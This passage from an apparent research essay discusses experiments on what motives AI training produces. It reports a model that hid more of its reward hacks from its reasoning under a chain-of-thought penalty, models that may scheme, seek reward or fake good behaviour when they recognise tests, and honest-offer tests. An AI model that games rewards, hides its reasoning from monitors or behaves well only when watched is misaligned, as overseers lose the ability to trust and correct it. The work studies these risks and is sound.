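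The shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

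Policy gradient makes this outcome easy to understand. Suppose that a model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning with probability m. It then takes the shortcut with probability h₁ if it has mentioned it and h₀ if it hasn't. Taking the shortcut earns a reward of b, and mentioning it costs c. The average reward is

J = b[m·h₁ + (1 − m)·h₀] − c·m

The slopes for mentioning a shortcut and for taking one silently are

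∂J/∂m = b(h₁ − h₀) − c

∂J/∂h₀ = b(1 − m)

If the penalty is larger than what the model gains by planning the shortcut in writing, the first slope is negative and training makes the model mention shortcuts less. The second slope is positive whatever the size of the penalty, so training also makes silent shortcuts more likely. This second slope gets steeper as m falls, because a model that mentions shortcuts less often has more episodes where it can be rewarded for silent ones.

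An update therefore acts on computations in proportion to their effect on the reward. Training penalised the computations that put a shortcut into words, but it could still reward those that carried it out. Removing the words would have removed the shortcut only if the model had to write out its plan to follow it. Inoculation prompting also depends on updates working this way.

In a similar Google run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the model stopped mentioning hacking because of the penalty, not just because it got better at its tasks. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

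The size of the effect could differ in other models. Cheng observes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which might make it easier to train them to leave something out. Even in this run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. But a similar penalty on o3 could have made it discuss its grader less without making it less inclined to break a promise for a better grade. Højmark and colleagues' method has an advantage here because it compares what two copies of a model do, without relying on their explanations.

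## Experiments that would tell the predictions apart

The o3 checkpoints all came from one training run, and Brown and Young trained a single agent for each history in their mazes. One run can show that an outcome is possible, but it gives little idea of how often training would produce it, which is largely where the rival predictions differ. Repeated runs should produce the same motive if training reliably picks the simplest of several that score equally well, but they may produce different ones if training keeps whatever motive the network happened to learn early.

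### One training run, many seeds

The simplest test is to repeat a training run and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers then observe what each trained model does in situations where the candidate motives would lead to different actions.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained copy of BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples like those used in training, every version scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A second test included pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, but they varied much less on most of the test's other constructions.

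In 2022 Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger set out two hypotheses about such variation. Under high path dependence, small changes in training lead to different systems, what a system learns early persists, and a check halfway through training predicts the result. Under low path dependence, runs converge on similar systems, better mechanisms replace early ones, and a forecaster can compare finished systems without considering how training reached them. Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether runs that produce similar systems are also stable during training. Every run might go through the same large change late in training, so a halfway check would mislead even though the runs ended up alike.

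Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, came closer to testing motives, because their training examples fitted two rules equally well. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network could learn the grammatical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, or a shortcut based on word order. The team used 80 random seeds in each setting. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules, which means they followed neither consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, but the seed still affected which rule they followed.

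An average would have hidden this, because a mean of 70% could come from 80 networks that all switch between two rules, or from 56 that always follow one rule and 24 that always follow the other. A forecast of values should therefore give a probability for each outcome.

#### Scatter and path dependence

Random draws would vary too, so showing that the path matters takes a branching design. Researchers train several networks, save each one partway, and continue training several copies of each with different data orders. Let V_b be the variance between families of copies, and V_w the variance within them. The share of the variation that the early state explains is

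ρ = V_b / (V_b + V_w)

ρ (rho) is close to 1 if the early state determines the outcome. It is close to 0 if later training erases the early state, no matter how much the outcomes vary.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned each on a new geometric task. The pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on questions that combined two groups of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When they fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, the copies of a model mostly reached similar accuracy. Only models near the boundary between good and bad generalization varied much.

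The difference lay in how the models represented the cities internally. Training two poor models to match a good model's internal activity raised their accuracy to about 0.28, while training them to match its outputs left their accuracy at about 0.07. This is good evidence of path dependence in one small setting, but it concerns an ability, and nobody has shown that motives behave the same way.

Larger models may vary less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of language models trained from different seeds. The predictions diverged early in training, then slowly converged again in the larger models but never in the smaller ones. But models with similar losses can still have different abilities. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a small language model, reset the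 last layer of each at random, and trained them further. The training losses formed a single smooth group, while the scores on multiple-choice questions split into two.

The results of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also vary a lot between runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment and found it consistently across seeds in only two. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs that rewarded accuracy and differed only in their seed. One measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs. This variation was larger than the difference between that reward and another one, so a single run could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about what the reward does.

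#### How many runs are enough

Suppose that 20 runs all produce the same motive. If a different motive appears with probability p in each run, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If 20 runs all end the same way, up to about 14% of runs could still end differently, at 95% confidence. Thirty identical outcomes bring that limit below 10%, 59 below 5%, and 299 below 1%. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of the 278 models (5.4%) generalised well. A study with 20 seeds would have found no such models about a third of the time.

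To apply this to motives, researchers could train coding agents on tasks where two motives earn equal reward, then test them where the motives conflict. The simplicity view predicts that nearly every run will end with the same motive. If early motives persist, runs may end with different motives, but copies trained from the same halfway checkpoint should end with the same one. The behavioural selection model makes no prediction when the motives tie, but if one earns slightly more reward, it predicts that more runs will end with that motive as training gets longer. A sceptic expects that neither the reward nor the halfway checkpoint will predict the outcome.

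Some runs should also include a brief early intervention, such as 100 steps with an added penalty on the weights. Even if almost every random seed leads to the same motive, the intervention might lead to a different one. That would show that the motive depends on the path training takes.

### Swapping the order of training

One way to test whether early training lasts is to train one network on stage A then B and another on B then A, then train both on the same final stage, C. If only the last stage affected the result, the two networks would end up the same. Without C, the swap would be a poor test, because the networks would differ even if only the last stage mattered, since one would end with B and the other with A.

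Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) did this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, using a partly pretrained language model of about a billion parameters. They trained one copy on 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of safety text and then 500 million of filtered web text, and another copy on the same text in the reverse order. Both copies then got the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training for helpfulness, which made them refuse those requests less often. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell during preference training.

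| Test of harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The order clearly mattered, and the more recent text had the stronger effect. That counts against a simple rule that what a model learns first lasts longest.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the difference in advance. In a related comparison, Lu and colleagues ended pretraining with either safety text or web text. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models scored within about a point of each other on refusals, capability and instruction-following. Both then learned equally well to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers through reinforcement learning, but the refusal rate fell by 6.1 points in the model with safety text and by 16.9 points in the other.

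The effect was also smaller in models with more pretraining. In the preference-training comparison, the safety text preserved about 9 points of refusal when it made up 1% of the earlier training, but only about half a point when it made up 0.0125%. More refusal also does not by itself show that a model cares about harm. The model with safety text refused more harmless requests too, and a classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

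The result can also depend on when the model is tested. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI systems affected pretrained models most when they came late in pretraining, but that this advantage disappeared after the training stages that followed.

Order may matter more in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes checkpoints that reached the same accuracy by different methods but then responded very differently to the same kind of reinforcement learning.

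A version for motives could reward honest reports in stage A, finished tasks in stage B, and correct code in stage C, where honesty and finishing never conflict, and then test the model on tasks where they do. If SGD behaves like random sampling from all the solutions that fit, the order of A and B should not affect the result. If training moves to the nearest motive that scores well, the preference the model had on entering stage C should survive. Latent policy gradients predict an effect of order mainly where two goals share a feature, so the experiment should include both an overlapping pair of goals and an unrelated pair.

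### Changing how often a model thinks about its grader

Turner and Christiano disagree about whether training can make an agent want reward if it seldom thinks about reward. To test this, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model before reinforcement learning so that thoughts about the grader appear in 0.1%, 1% or 10% of their reasoning on coding tasks. Other copies would get the same amount of fine-tuning on a neutral subject, such as how fast the code runs. Half of each group would then go through reinforcement learning with correct tests, and the other half with tests that include some faulty ones.

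The closest precedent is *Shallow Beliefs*, which used documents to change a model's beliefs about reward hacking before reinforcement learning began. Its training environment had 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and the control was a version with the loopholes closed. The researchers did four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition. The proposed experiment would instead change how often a thought occurs, while keeping the model's opinion of hacking as unchanged as possible.

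As with any rare action, a thought that starts out ten times as rare should take about ten times as long to become common. So if Christiano's argument is right, all the copies trained with faulty tests should eventually favour the grader, with the 0.1% copies doing so last. If Turner's argument is right, the 0.1% copies may first learn some other motive, and further training would not close the gap. Both accounts are consistent with a gap at the end of a short run, so the runs have to be long enough to show whether it is shrinking.

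When the tests are correct, thinking about the grader won't necessarily increase the copies' reward, and they might keep their starting habits. If they still came to think about the grader more often, that would suggest that doing so helps with ordinary tasks.

Contrastive belief updates would be a better measure of the result than counting mentions of the grader, since they measure whether the model's actions follow what it believes the grader wants. The experiment begins by changing how often the model mentions the grader, so counting mentions would be a bad measure.

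### Honest tests

A model might seek reward in the current episode or influence over what AI systems do after deployment. Both motives produce the same behaviour in ordinary training. An honest test separates them by truthfully offering reward for something the developers don't want. Carlsmith contrasts this with a trap, which deceives a model into thinking it can misbehave unnoticed. An advanced model may detect the trap.

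Developers might truthfully tell a model that a dishonest answer will earn a high reward in this episode, that they would prefer an honest one, and that they will retrain the model if it takes the reward. They need to state their preference because a model that follows instructions could otherwise take the offer as permission. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a more extreme version, in which developers give a model control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

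| What the model wants | Likely response to the offer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | Accepts | Later retraining doesn't reduce this reward |
| Influence in deployment | Refuses | The developers would retrain it before deploying it |
| Power later, for a goal of its own | Usually refuses | Accepting would reveal its motive |
| What the developers intended | Refuses | The developers asked for an honest answer |

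Accepting the offer is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a model could refuse from either good or dangerous motives. A model with a patchwork of habits could accept or refuse, depending on which habits the offer activates.

Carlsmith considers offering schemers something more flexible than reward, such as a secure computing cluster to use as they like. The difficulty is that developers don't know what a schemer wants, and it may expect to get much more by waiting. If the offer is worth v to it and successful scheming would be worth V, with probability q, it should accept only if

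v > qV

If V is a thousand times v, the schemer should refuse whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 0.1%.

A reward-seeker may also refuse if it doesn't believe the offer. Redwood Research points out that it may suspect developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train against what it did. A reputation for honesty could help, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is an attempt to let models trust sincere offers from companies. Methods that plant false beliefs undermine this trust, so researchers should at least avoid using them on the copies that take honest tests. They could also check whether a model believes them by offering reward for something harmless but mildly unwanted, such as an oddly formatted answer. A model that accepts this offer but refuses to lie for reward probably has some reason other than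 disbelief.

Training a model on its failures would spoil the test. Redwood Research warns that a reward-seeker might learn only to disbelieve such offers, or that training might replace it with an influence-seeking model that passes. Leaving the test out of training doesn't fully solve this, because developers who keep changing their training methods until some model passes are still selecting for models that pass.

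### Reading objectives from checkpoints

All these experiments require researchers to list the candidate motives beforehand. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, offer a way to find candidates that nobody thought of. Their method, Obj-Disco, starts from a series of saved checkpoints and the rewards that their answers received. It approximates the reward R for an answer y to a prompt x as a combination of a few objectives stated in plain language:

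R(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y))

Each r scores the answer on one objective, such as conciseness, and C combines the scores. The method builds the list of objectives greedily. In each round, a language model compares answers from successive checkpoints on the prompts where the current list explains the reward worst, and proposes new objectives. The method picks the one that most reduces the remaining error. It then checks that other models can score the objective from its description and that the scores follow a regular trend over training.

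In tests on popular reward models, the lists accounted for more than 90% of the reward behaviour. In a safety case study, the method showed that training had made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, a change that other methods rarely detected.

However, an objective that explains the reward may not be the one the model learned. On CoinRun's training levels, "reaches the coin" and "moves right" would explain the reward equally well, so Obj-Disco could pick either. It would be most useful for suggesting possible objectives that researchers then distinguish by experiment.

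### Writing the forecasts down first

If an agent fails to acquire the predicted motive, a defender of the prediction can say that training was too short, that the tasks were too similar, or that another motive was nearer. Registering a forecast before the experiment rules out some of these excuses. The forecast should specify the number of runs, when training stops, how researchers will classify the outcomes, and a probability for each.

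The probabilities determine how much the result should change anyone's mind. Suppose the chance that at least 18 of 20 runs will share a motive is 80% under the simplicity view and 20% under the view that early motives persist. That result would multiply the odds in favour of the simplicity view by four. If the chance were 80% under both views, the result would not change the odds.

Choosing the measure in advance also matters. If training has no effect, a team that tests 20 unrelated behaviours, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, still has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect.

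Some recent work comes close to forecasting the results of training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far apart training data and test questions are in a model's internal activity before fine-tuning. In all twelve settings tested, questions closer to the training data drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. *SimHack* (2026) uses simulated training dynamics to predict when detectable reward hacking will begin, before any full reinforcement learning run. Its predictions tracked the changes in onset when researchers varied the model's size, the learning rate, the number of attempts and the order of prompts. Both methods use only information available beforehand, which is an advance over explaining results in hindsight. But they predict misbehaviour without identifying the motive behind it, and several motives could produce the same behaviour.

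### When the model recognises the test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that an AI system which recognises an evaluation might behave as its evaluators want and pursue other aims in deployment. It compares this to Volkswagen programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch temporarily to a cleaner mode.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability m when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises the test with probability d, researchers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

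(1 − d)·m

A model that misbehaves half the time, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, would appear to misbehave only 5% of the time. Training with more seeds doesn't correct this, because every run might produce a model that recognises the test. The 14% limit from twenty clean results is on how often training produces a model that misbehaves in the test, and it may not apply to deployment.

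Publicly registering a forecast can add to the problem, because the description of the test may end up in a later model's training data. Researchers could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast and release the text after the experiment, so that readers could check that it hadn't changed.

Honest tests are less vulnerable because they don't depend on hiding anything, provided the model believes the offer. Researchers can also test a model repeatedly as it develops. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recommends auditing checkpoints during training because a reward-seeker may score well on alignment tests once it knows what they reward. An early checkpoint may be worse at recognising tests, though its motives may also still be changing. If a preference for the grader grows across checkpoints and then suddenly disappears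 just as the model starts to identify its tests, researchers should suspect concealment before concluding that the motive has gone.
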